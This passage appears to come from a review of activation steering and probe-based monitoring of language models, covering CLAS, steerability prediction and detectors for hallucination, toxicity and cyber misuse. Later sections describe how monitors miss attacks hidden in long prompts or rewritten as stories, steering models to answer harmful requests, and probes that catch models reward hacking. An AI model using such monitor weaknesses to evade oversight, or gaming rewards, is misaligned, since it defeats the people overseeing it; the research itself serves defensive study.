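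These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers picked each best layer after seeing the results. But Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt, and its choices consistently did better than a fixed layer. Steering every block, as in the *Science* study, partly avoids the problem of choosing a layer because the best block is always included, but it also steers blocks where steering may do harm.

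### What a failed attempt means

The small Llama had usable directions for most fears, but anyone who tested it only with the closing marker would have had good reason to think otherwise. Recording a different token was enough to find them. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. If an auditor extracts a vector for deception and it does nothing, the auditor should try other tokens, labels and blocks before drawing a conclusion. Extracting a new vector takes less than a minute, so most of the time goes into generating and judging the steered answers.

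Trying more settings also creates more opportunities for a misleading success. The benchmark already counts the best coefficient for each question, which calls for caution because one vector can have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A vector extracted from labelled prompts may behave more simply, since it isn't trained to do this. Still, a concept that appears at only one of ten coefficients is less convincing than one that grows steadily as the coefficient rises.

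Davarmanesh and colleagues used the original study's training prompts, questions and judge (GPT-4o). This makes the comparison with the *Science* settings fair, but their results share the benchmark's weaknesses, such as giving credit for stereotypes and very short answers. They also compared versions of their rule on the same 512 concepts that they used for the final scores, so the rule may fit this benchmark a little better than it would fit new concepts. A test on different concepts and questions, with the rule and the coefficient fixed beforehand, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

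### Prompts without an added sentence

The attention rule works only if the prompts labelled 1 contain a sentence that introduces the concept. The Wikipedia sentences about Isaac and Cam Newton and the product reviews with star ratings have no such introduction. For data like this, the researcher has to choose the token another way.

One option is to average the activations of many tokens. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for human languages worked better when the researchers averaged over all tokens than when they used only the last one. Every word in a text shows which language it is in, but the last token may be just a full stop.

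*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of choosing or combining tokens on almost 38,000 passages of ordinary text, covering 17 concepts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main measure was the chance that a probe scores a random passage with the concept higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the last token gave 0.764 on average, and the best method, which combines windows of tokens, gave 0.780. The gap was larger for six concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration, at between 0.042 and 0.113. Switching from difference in means to the extraction method of Zou and colleagues changed the average by about 0.15, far more than the choice of tokens did.

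This is the reverse of what Davarmanesh and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. Agarwal mainly compared how well concepts could be detected in passages that are mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, where the evidence may be spread over many words. When Agarwal used the vectors for steering, most had little effect, even for concepts that the probes detected well, and differences between ways of choosing tokens were hardly larger than the noise. The very large effect of token choice on the 512 concepts may therefore be specific to prompts whose contrast comes from one added sentence.

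The new choices haven't become standard, even among the researchers behind the original method. Radhakrishnan worked on both the attention study and the later one by Hsu and colleagues, which still uses the last token at every block, yes-or-no labels and steering after every block. Many prompts in the later study are ordinary requests, so the attention rule would need changes to apply to them. A different choice of token might still improve the study's steering scores or widen the small differences between its extraction methods.

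## Setting the strength for each input

Better tokens and labels improve a concept vector, but steering also requires choosing a coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. A coefficient that works well on average can fail on many individual prompts. If it is too small for a prompt, the model gives a sensible answer without the concept, which researchers call under-steering. A coefficient that is too large causes over-steering, which makes the answer repetitive, irrelevant or incoherent.

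In one test by Hsu and colleagues, steering with a fixed coefficient did not improve a model's maths score. They gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters school maths problems, told it to output only the final answer, and steered it towards reasoning step by step. They tried 20 coefficients and kept the one that scored best on a few tuning problems. On new problems, the steered model got 30% right, compared with 32% without steering.

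Searching for a coefficient is also slow. With 20 coefficients and ten tuning prompts, the model writes 200 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each, and for most tasks a judge model then scores them.

### Why one coefficient doesn't suit every prompt

Suppose someone asks a model how it feels about a wedding, and the next word can only be "fine", "worried" or "terrified". Before the readout computes probabilities, it gives each word a score. In a simple readout, steering with coefficient $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon m_z$ to the score of word $z$, where $m_z$ measures how strongly the concept vector favours that word. The new probability is

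$$p_z(\varepsilon) = \frac{p_z(0)\, e^{\varepsilon m_z}}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}(0)\, e^{\varepsilon m_{z'}}}.$$

With a "fear of marriage" vector, let $m_z$ be 0 for "fine", 1 for "worried" and 2 for "terrified". For two invented prompts that start from different probabilities, the results in per cent are:

| Coefficient | A: "fine" | A: "worried" | A: "terrified" | B: "fine" | B: "worried" | B: "terrified" |
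|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 98.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 4.0 | 22.1 |

A coefficient of 2 greatly changes the model's answer to prompt A but hardly affects its answer to prompt B. At 4, steering begins to work on B, but the model now answers A with "terrified" about five times out of six. As the coefficient increases, the probability of "worried" on prompt A rises and then falls, because a word's probability rises only while its boost is larger than the average.

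Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified language model. The probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than those of tokens that belong to it, which leaves a useful range between the peaks. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on the few tokens that the vector boosts most, which is consistent with the repetitive text that over-steered models produce. The position of each peak depends on the prompt.

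Their proof assumes that every concept is a separate set of tokens and that a prompt contains only one concept, which they admit is unrealistic. But they tested their predictions on eleven real language models and found the same pattern. The theory explains why the best coefficient varies, but it can't predict the best one for a given prompt.

### Computing the coefficient from the activation

In April 2026 Hsu and colleagues, a group that includes Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin, proposed contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), and they revised the paper in November. CLAS keeps one concept vector per block and adds a second list of numbers, the sensing vector $c_\ell$. The software uses it to turn each activation into its own steering coefficient:

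$$\varepsilon_{\ell,t} = c_\ell \cdot [a_{\ell,t},\, 1], \qquad \tilde{a}_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} + \varepsilon_{\ell,t}\, v_\ell.$$

Here $[a_{\ell,t}, 1]$ is the activation with a 1 appended, so the last entry of the sensing vector is a constant term in the coefficient.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the sensing vector is (0.5, 0, −0.4). The activation (2, −1) gets the coefficient 0.5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) − 0.4 = 0.6, and the activation (0.4, 1) gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 − 0.4 = −0.2. Adding 0.6 times the concept vector (0.97, 0.23) to the first activation strengthens the concept at that token and gives about (2.58, −0.86). Adding −0.2 times the concept vector to the second weakens the concept there and gives about (0.21, 0.95).

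The formula can also hold a concept at a chosen level $b$. If the sensing vector consists of $-v_\ell$ followed by the constant $b$, the coefficient is $b - v_\ell \cdot a_{\ell,t}$, the difference between $b$ and the activation's current position along the concept vector. A token already at level $b$ is then not steered. No fixed coefficient could do this, although training may not find this solution.

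To train the sensing vectors, the researchers pair prompts that don't ask for a behaviour with answers that show it. In the programming task, the prompt gives a problem without naming a language, and the answer is in C++. The sensing vectors start at zero, so there is no steering at first. An optimiser then adjusts them to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \log p\!\left(z^{(i)}_t \,\middle|\, x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}_{<t};\, c_1, \dots, c_L\right),$$

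where $x^{(i)}$ is a prompt, $z^{(i)}_t$ is token $t$ of its answer and $z^{(i)}_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the total, and one at 50% adds only 0.7. The optimiser therefore looks for coefficients that make the sample answers likely.

The model's weights and the concept vectors stay fixed while the sensing vectors are trained. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sensing vectors contain about 131,000 numbers. Unlike concept extraction, this training requires a backward pass through the model, but the model only processes the sample answers and doesn't have to generate any.

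### Results on eleven tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with four models: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In some tasks, steering should override the prompt, for example by producing obscure vocabulary despite a prompt for childlike vocabulary, or the right answer despite a prompt for a wrong one. In others, the model should turn a negative film review into a positive one, or translate a quotation into both Chinese and French when the prompt doesn't specify a language.

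For most tasks, the researchers extracted the vector from 200 labelled prompts and trained the sensing vectors on ten answers. They used another 100 labelled prompts to choose the extraction settings and ten more answers to decide when to stop training, so a new task needs somewhat more data than the first 200 prompts and ten answers. Each test used 50 new prompts. According to the revised paper, GPT-5 mini was the judge for nine tasks and code checked the other two. The April version names o3-mini as the judge but reports the same scores for the steered models.

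The comparison includes two methods of fine-tuning with few parameters. LoRA adds a small trainable matrix to a layer's weights, and ReFT adds a small trainable change to the activations. In the version tested here, ReFT has the same form as CLAS, but training chooses the direction as well as the coefficient. The table gives the average accuracy on ten tasks in per cent, and the average tuning time over all 11 tasks:

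| Model | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed coefficient | Tuning time, CLAS | Tuning time, fixed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7B) | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 | 2 min 48 s | 1 h 0 min |
| Llama (70B) | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 | 3 min 38 s | 2 h 57 min |
| Llama (8B) | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 3 min 15 s | 1 h 5 min |
| Llama (1B) | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 | 1 min 8 s | 36 min |

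CLAS did better than a fixed coefficient in 35 of the 44 combinations of model and task. On the maths problems where fixed steering failed, CLAS raised Qwen's accuracy from 30% to 88%. But on the short-summary task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, CLAS scored 68% and the fixed coefficient scored 89%. With only 50 test prompts, a gap of a few points on one task may be chance, but a gap of 21 points probably isn't, so CLAS can make steering worse.

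The ten-task average excludes the task of making a model answer harmful requests, because the ten training answers for that task contain only the opening of a response. LoRA and ReFT scored 2% or less on it, and in one sample both repeated the opening sentence until the end of the text. CLAS scored between 65% and 88%, and a fixed coefficient scored between 39% and 76%. These two methods presumably did better because their concept vector was learned from complete labelled prompts and so provided information missing from the unfinished answers.

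This points to an imbalance in the whole comparison. CLAS had labelled prompts as well as sample answers, and the fine-tuning methods had only the answers. Labelled prompts are cheap, so the comparison is fair for someone who has them and can't easily get more answers. With more answers, the gap narrows, as the averages over all 11 tasks show:

| Training answers | Method | Qwen (7B) | Llama (70B) | Llama (8B) | Llama (1B) |
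|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| 10 | LoRA | 71.7 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |
| 10 | ReFT | 69.8 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| 100 | CLAS | 88.6 | 90.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| 100 | LoRA | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| 100 | ReFT | 87.9 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 74.0 |
| 450 | CLAS | 89.5 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 69.6 |
| 450 | LoRA | 86.6 | 87.4 | 82.1 | 68.7 |
| 450 | ReFT | 86.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 73.5 |

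With 100 answers, both fine-tuning methods overtake CLAS on the two smaller Llama models. LoRA gets worse on all four models with 450 answers, although more data shouldn't normally hurt. The researchers used the same training settings for every task and model, so LoRA might have done better with settings chosen for each case. The strongest evidence for CLAS is therefore in the rows with ten answers.

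CLAS's improvement over fixed steering could come from its training objective rather than from varying the coefficient. To check, Hsu and colleagues used the same objective to choose fixed coefficients. On Qwen, a single coefficient averaged 49.0% over the 11 tasks, and a separate coefficient for each block averaged 54.3%. Both did worse than the slow search with a judge, which averaged 65.1%. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is because the objective rewards only the particular sample answers, while a judge accepts any good answer. Since CLAS reached 86.5% with the same objective, its advantage must come from adapting to the context.

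### Steering one answer in two directions

A coefficient that varies by token can also steer in different directions within a single answer. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a document in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The output had to contain an exact copy of the document and two edited versions, the first with simple vocabulary and the second with complex vocabulary. Two further tests contrasted negative with positive sentiment and wordy with short text.

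Each test used one concept vector per block. A negative coefficient produces the first field's behaviour, and a positive coefficient produces the second's. Attention carries the name of the current field into the activations, so a sensing vector can give different coefficients in different fields. On all four models, CLAS produced both behaviours with high accuracy and kept the JSON valid. The copies typically had a similarity to the original above 0.98, where 1 means identical.

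The researchers also tried 40 fixed coefficients, positive and negative. None could do well on both fields, because the fields, by design, needed coefficients of opposite sign. The more informative result is that many failed on both, including some strong enough to produce the behaviour in ordinary text. At that strength, they often broke the JSON first. This matters for software that reads a model's output, because one misplaced bracket can make a well-steered answer useless.

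A separate team, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), has since used sensing vectors to combine languages with other behaviours. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* tested nine models, nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous writing. For single attributes, CLAS scored higher than a fixed coefficient on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. The score combines success at the behaviour with relevance to the question and heavily penalises a low value on either, so a model that writes fluent German about the wrong subject scores poorly.

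In their setting, the original training objective sometimes drove the coefficients towards zero. To prevent this, they added the penalty

$$\lambda \cdot \operatorname{average}\left[(\varepsilon_{\ell,t} - \varepsilon_\star)^2\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_\star$ is the best fixed coefficient for the model and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Results were substantially worse without it. This gives up part of the saving in time, because someone has to find a good fixed coefficient first. Hsu and colleagues have no such term, but they train the constant part of the coefficient at a much higher rate than the rest, which may help it move away from zero.

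Sensing vectors trained separately don't combine well. Each is trained on activations that no other vector has altered, but adding a second concept vector alters them. For pairs of a language and a behaviour, fixed coefficients averaged 49.6%, separately trained sensing vectors 64.8% and jointly trained ones 82.5%. The concept vectors were nearly perpendicular and stayed the same, so the improvement came from coordinating their strengths. In a Llama model, joint training made the two coefficients larger together and more often opposite in sign. Each combination needs its own round of joint training.

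### Effects on other tasks

An operator who leaves steering switched on also needs the model to handle unrelated requests. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11, this time with prompts that clearly asked for each behaviour. These are the ranges of the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points:

| Steered towards | CLAS | Fixed coefficient | LoRA | ReFT |
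|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | −6.6 to +1.3 | −14.3 to −1.6 | −5.1 to +0.6 | −10.8 to −0.7 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −30.5 to −3.6 | −12.2 to +0.1 | −34.0 to −7.5 | −55.1 to −14.5 |
| Answering harmful requests | −18.7 to −1.2 | −9.6 to +3.5 | −67.2 to −44.6 | −67.5 to −30.9 |

CLAS avoided the collapse of the fine-tuning methods in the last row. However, a fixed coefficient did less damage than CLAS on three of the four models steered towards refusing toxic requests, and on the two larger Llama models steered towards answering harmful ones. The averages include the target task, so they understate the harm to other tasks. When CLAS steered the largest Llama towards refusing toxic requests, accuracy on that task rose by 44 points, but it fell by 88 points on general-knowledge questions and by 85 on translation.

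This is probably because all the sample answers in the training data for a task come from that task, so they contain little information about which other requests the model should handle normally. A coefficient that depends on context can still be wrong in a context unlike the training prompts. Another method, DSAS, trains a predictor to separate prompts that need steering from neutral ones, then uses its output to scale the steering. Adding neutral prompts with ordinary answers to the CLAS training set might have a similar effect.

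Gurgurov and colleagues report more favourable results. They tested two Llama models on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, where average accuracy was 70.7% without steering. Steering one attribute lowered accuracy to 68.1% with CLAS and 62.3% with a fixed coefficient. Steering two attributes lowered it to 63.9% with jointly trained sensing vectors and 41.6% with fixed coefficients. The side effects evidently depend on the target, and refusal is particularly risky because a model that refuses gets almost every other task wrong.

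### Does the extraction method still matter?

Learning the strength seems to make the choice of extraction method less important. Gurgurov and colleagues used difference-in-means vectors throughout, so the gains from CLAS don't depend on an RFM. Hsu and colleagues had already found only small differences between the RFM and two simpler methods with fixed coefficients. CLAS worked roughly as well with random directions as with RFM vectors on about half of their tasks.

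On those tasks, a better extraction method can hardly improve the result. It could still help on the others, such as obscure vocabulary and short summaries, where random directions mostly failed. For someone who only wants to steer a model, difference in means with learned coefficients is a reasonable first choice because it is the easiest to compute. The RFM has advantages for detecting concepts, which this recommendation does not cover.

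### Predicting success from the first few tokens

CLAS uses training to avoid searching for a coefficient. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the June 2026 study of 150 concepts, reduces the computation needed for the search by predicting the outcome before the model finishes its answer. The researchers collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models and had a judge model label each as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

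For each answer, they compared the activations with and without steering at a few of the first six generated tokens and at several depths after the steered layer. Their measurements included the size of the change and its cosine with the concept vector, which shows how well later layers preserved the steering direction. They gave these measurements to a set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The direction of the change was more informative than its size, and the first two tokens provided over three quarters of the predictive information.

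The researchers measure accuracy with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and gives the three outcomes equal weight; a perfect score is 1. With difference-in-means vectors, the predictor scored about 0.8 on new prompts about familiar concepts and about 0.7 on 30 concepts it had never seen. Scores were somewhat lower with vectors from a trained probe. The predictor caught around 90% of over-steered answers, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered. These two outcomes are easy to confuse because a concept may appear only late in an answer, or so faintly that even a judge could choose either label.

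Such a predictor can rank the candidate coefficients for a prompt, so the model writes full answers only for the most promising ones. With up to 20 full attempts per prompt, this reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every coefficient and generated 11% as many tokens. A judge still has to recognise the successful answer, and the search uses the finished answers to pick each prompt's coefficient, as the scoring of the 512-concept benchmark does.

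Building the training data took about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors for each combination of model and extraction method, so the approach saves time overall only when used for many searches. All three models were small, and neither extraction method was an RFM. A simpler predictor that reads a single activation did about as well on familiar concepts when the researchers chose the best token and layer, but its score dropped by 9 to 13 points on new concepts.

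The training examples may reveal problems with steering even earlier. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines how clearly activations with a concept separate from those without it, for instance by comparing the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. Clearer separation was associated with better steering across several model families. This measure is stricter than checking whether a flat boundary can divide the training prompts, which is almost always possible. Poor separation would be a reason to rewrite the examples before tuning coefficients, though it doesn't show which coefficient a particular prompt needs.

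## Using concept vectors to monitor a model

To monitor a model, the software reads its activations without changing them. A separate predictor uses these activations to estimate whether a concept is present, such as toxicity in a request or a falsehood in an answer. In theory, the RFM is more useful for monitoring than for steering, because a detector can use several directions per block.

### From many projections to one score

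Beaglehole and colleagues describe the procedure in the February 2025 preprint, which is also the source of all their detection results below. They take the activation $a_\ell$ of a text's last token at each block $\ell$ and project it onto that block's $m$ concept vectors $v_{\ell,1}, \dots, v_{\ell,m}$. They then join the projections from all $L$ blocks into one list:

$$b = (v_{1,1} \cdot a_1, \; \dots, \; v_{1,m} \cdot a_1, \; \dots, \; v_{L,1} \cdot a_L, \; \dots, \; v_{L,m} \cdot a_L).$$

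A final predictor converts this list into a score. With two vectors at each of 32 blocks, the predictor takes 64 numbers as input instead of the 131,072 in the original activations.

The final predictor can be a linear or logistic regression, or another RFM. Suppose a model has two blocks with one vector each, and the text's projections onto those vectors are 1.2 and 0.4. If a linear regression has learned the weights 0.5 and 0.25 and the constant −0.1, the score is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags the text.

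Combining blocks helps when their errors differ. If two blocks measured a concept equally well with independent errors, averaging them would reduce the error by about 30%. In practice, each block passes on much of its input, so the errors are correlated and the gain is smaller.

The final predictor is trained on examples that the block-level predictors didn't train on. The block-level predictors score almost perfectly on their own training prompts at any block, so those scores would reveal little about which blocks are reliable.

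Monitoring this way takes very little computation. The 64 projections take about 260,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model to process a single token. A judge model has to process the whole text again.

### Seven tests from February 2025

Beaglehole and colleagues tested the method on seven detection tasks. Two come from HaluEval, which contains true and false answers to factual questions and responses to general requests. FAVA contains passages that may include a hallucination, and HaluEval-Wild contains six types of questions that tend to cause hallucinations. The other three tasks are to recognise harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages from users (ToxicChat) and untrue statements (TruthGen). For comparison, the researchers asked Llama itself and GPT-4o a short question, such as "Yes or no, is the answer to the following question factual?"

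Accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 70 of 1,000 messages are toxic, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 93% of the time. The researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the monitor catches):

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

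The monitor that flags nothing has an F1 of 0. A monitor that flags 50 messages, 35 of them toxic, has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.58. Its accuracy is 95%, only two percentage points higher than that of the monitor that flags nothing.

These are the F1 scores for methods that join all the blocks and use the same kind of predictor at both stages, along with those of the two judges. The first four columns use Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the last three use Llama 3.3 with 70 billion:

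| Method | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression | 0.931 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 0.619 | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression | 0.934 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Llama, asked directly | 0.525 | 0.542 | 0.000 | 0.373 | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
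| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.404 | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

The RFM and linear regression are within 0.01 of each other on six of the seven tasks. Logistic regression does much worse on FAVA, but the researchers ran it with default settings and tuned the other two methods. The researchers stress that an RFM was part of the best activation-based detector on all four hallucination tasks with the small Llama, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because four of the eight trained detectors in the comparison included an RFM.

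On HaluEval's questions, nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from training a predictor on activations, and the choice of predictor made almost no difference. Llama was right 60.0% of the time when asked directly. Logistic regression on the activations of a single block reached 92.8%, and combining the blocks raised this to 93.5%. Replacing logistic regression with RFMs raised it to 93.8%.

Even that gain may reflect answer length more than truth. False answers in HaluEval's question set tend to be longer than true ones, and classifying every answer of more than 27 characters as false gives 93.3% accuracy. A detector trained on labelled answers can learn this pattern, but GPT-4o, which scored 65.2%, had no examples to learn it from. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found the same problem on other benchmarks, with simple rules based on length that could rival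 complex hallucination detectors.

The general HaluEval task is a somewhat better test, because the concept vectors came from the question set and still helped on other kinds of response. But the final predictor trained on general responses, so it could have learned new shortcuts from them.

GPT-4o's results on the two HaluEval tasks are identical, including the error margins, which suggests a copying mistake. The results probably belong to the question set, because an accuracy of 65.2% with an F1 of 0.661 is possible only if at least 34% of the items are hallucinations, and another method's scores on the general task imply that at most 33% of its items are. The preprint therefore offers no reliable comparison with GPT-4o on general responses.

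The RFM's accuracy on FAVA was 68.4 ± 4.0%, against 66.9 ± 3.1% for GPT-4o, which was slightly ahead on F1. Each test set had only 100 passages, drawn from a pool of 460, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. On HaluEval-Wild, an RFM on a single block did best, with 70.2 ± 5.3%, and logistic regression on a single block reached 67.9 ± 4.9%. Both were far ahead of GPT-4o's 46.2%, but test sets of 50 questions are too small to rank the RFM against logistic regression.

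The results are clearer for harmful and toxic requests. On ToxicChat, the best general method used linear regression at both stages, without an RFM. Its F1 was 0.754, compared with 0.544 for GPT-4o, and was close to the 0.772 of a detector built specifically for that benchmark. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o's F1 of 0.127 means that it missed most of the harmful requests, though a longer prompt explaining what counts as harmful might have helped.

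All the test texts came from existing datasets, so Llama was reading text written by people or other models. A company that wants to catch its own model's hallucinations needs a detector that works while the model writes. Success on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a detector will do this, since a model may process its own mistakes differently from those it reads.

### Newer judges

Two studies from 2026 compare probes with judges stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Neither study uses an RFM. Both concern cyberattacks, where harmful requests can look almost the same as legitimate security work.

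Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured performance with a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Their selected probe had an error of 2.64%. This was close to the errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to act as judges (2.04% and 2.21%), at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The smaller Flash Lite, also used as a judge, had an error of 3.71%, and a simple linear probe had 6.18%.

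*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at each token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers divided long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model acting as judge, and set the alarm thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

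This lead partly reflects how the researchers made the labels. Another language model assigned them by working through a series of policy questions, with several calls per chunk. The researchers trained the probe on about a million of these labels and tested it on others made the same way. Kimi K3 had the policy in its prompt but only one call per chunk. The result shows that a probe can learn to reproduce the labels of a procedure that takes much more compute, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the probe is better than Kimi K3 at identifying cyber misuse.

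The probe lost most of its advantage on single requests outside agent sessions. At the same setting, it caught 78.7% of harmful requests and falsely flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and falsely flagged 2.9%. When Alfano and colleagues compared the methods only at false-alarm rates below 10%, all three judge models did better than the probe.

Their results also suggest that complex probes need a lot of data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probe with a running memory did about as well as the one without it. It did better only with more data, and it was still improving at a million chunks. An RFM trained on a few hundred prompts has far less data, so its nonlinear predictor has less chance to show an advantage.

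### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Most of what a deployed monitor checks is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe caught 91.4% of short attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short, ordinary requests. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, would still raise about 3,000 false alarms.

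Alfano and colleagues ran their monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them up to a million tokens long. The probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged only one (0.03%). The probe had far more opportunities to raise a false alarm because it scored every token, whereas judges such as Kimi K3 scored each session as a whole.

An operator can reduce mistakes by using a probe and a judge together. The operator accepts requests with very low probe scores, rejects those with very high scores and sends the uncertain ones to the judge. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error margins are wide, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

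Another option is to ask the model a question about the text and train a probe on the resulting activations. OpenAI's interpretability team recommends this in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) when enough computing power is available, because it needs few examples and works well on new kinds of text. Beaglehole and colleagues did something similar when they asked whether a fact was about Isaac Newton before extracting the vector. The extra question adds computation for every text, which reduces a probe's main advantage.

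### Kinds of text that the probe hasn't seen

The simple linear probe in the Gemini study missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. It had been trained only on short prompts, and it averaged its scores over all the tokens. If, for example, each token of an attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1, a prompt with 100 attack tokens and 50 others has an average of 3. With the same attack among 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

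Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long prompt also contains more harmless tokens that may score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long requests. The selected probe averages the scores over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long requests, although it too was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

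Beaglehole and colleagues use activations from only the last token. Attention can carry information forward from an earlier request to that token, but none of their tests used inputs close to this length. An operator could instead compute a score at every token, but would again have to decide how to combine the scores.

Attackers can also look for wording that a monitor doesn't recognise. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as parts of a story. Their selected probe missed 42% of these, and Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on a set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%. A monitor's ranking on one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

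In the study of Beam, an automated attacker succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against the model. When Alfano and colleagues replayed those attempts with their probe running, only 0.56% both succeeded and went undetected. But the attacker had never been run against the probe, so it had no chance to learn which attempts would be flagged. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours it sought, at least one successful attempt went unflagged.

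### Probes inside AI companies

Kramár and colleagues' work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic also uses a probe as the first screen for requests, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes, which add almost no computation, detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

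OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the results, reports two further uses. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that look for personal information in text handled by the Japanese company's AI agents. After training on artificial text, probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder generalized to real text much better than other probes. They performed about as well as judge models and cost far less. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model cheats to earn a high score instead of doing the task.

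Continuous monitoring still slows a model down, even when the probe's arithmetic is negligible. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the operator then has to pay for five processors instead of four.

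### Tracking character traits during training

A concept vector can also show how a model changes over time. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an automated procedure finds a persona vector from just a plain-language description of a trait. The procedure generates responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

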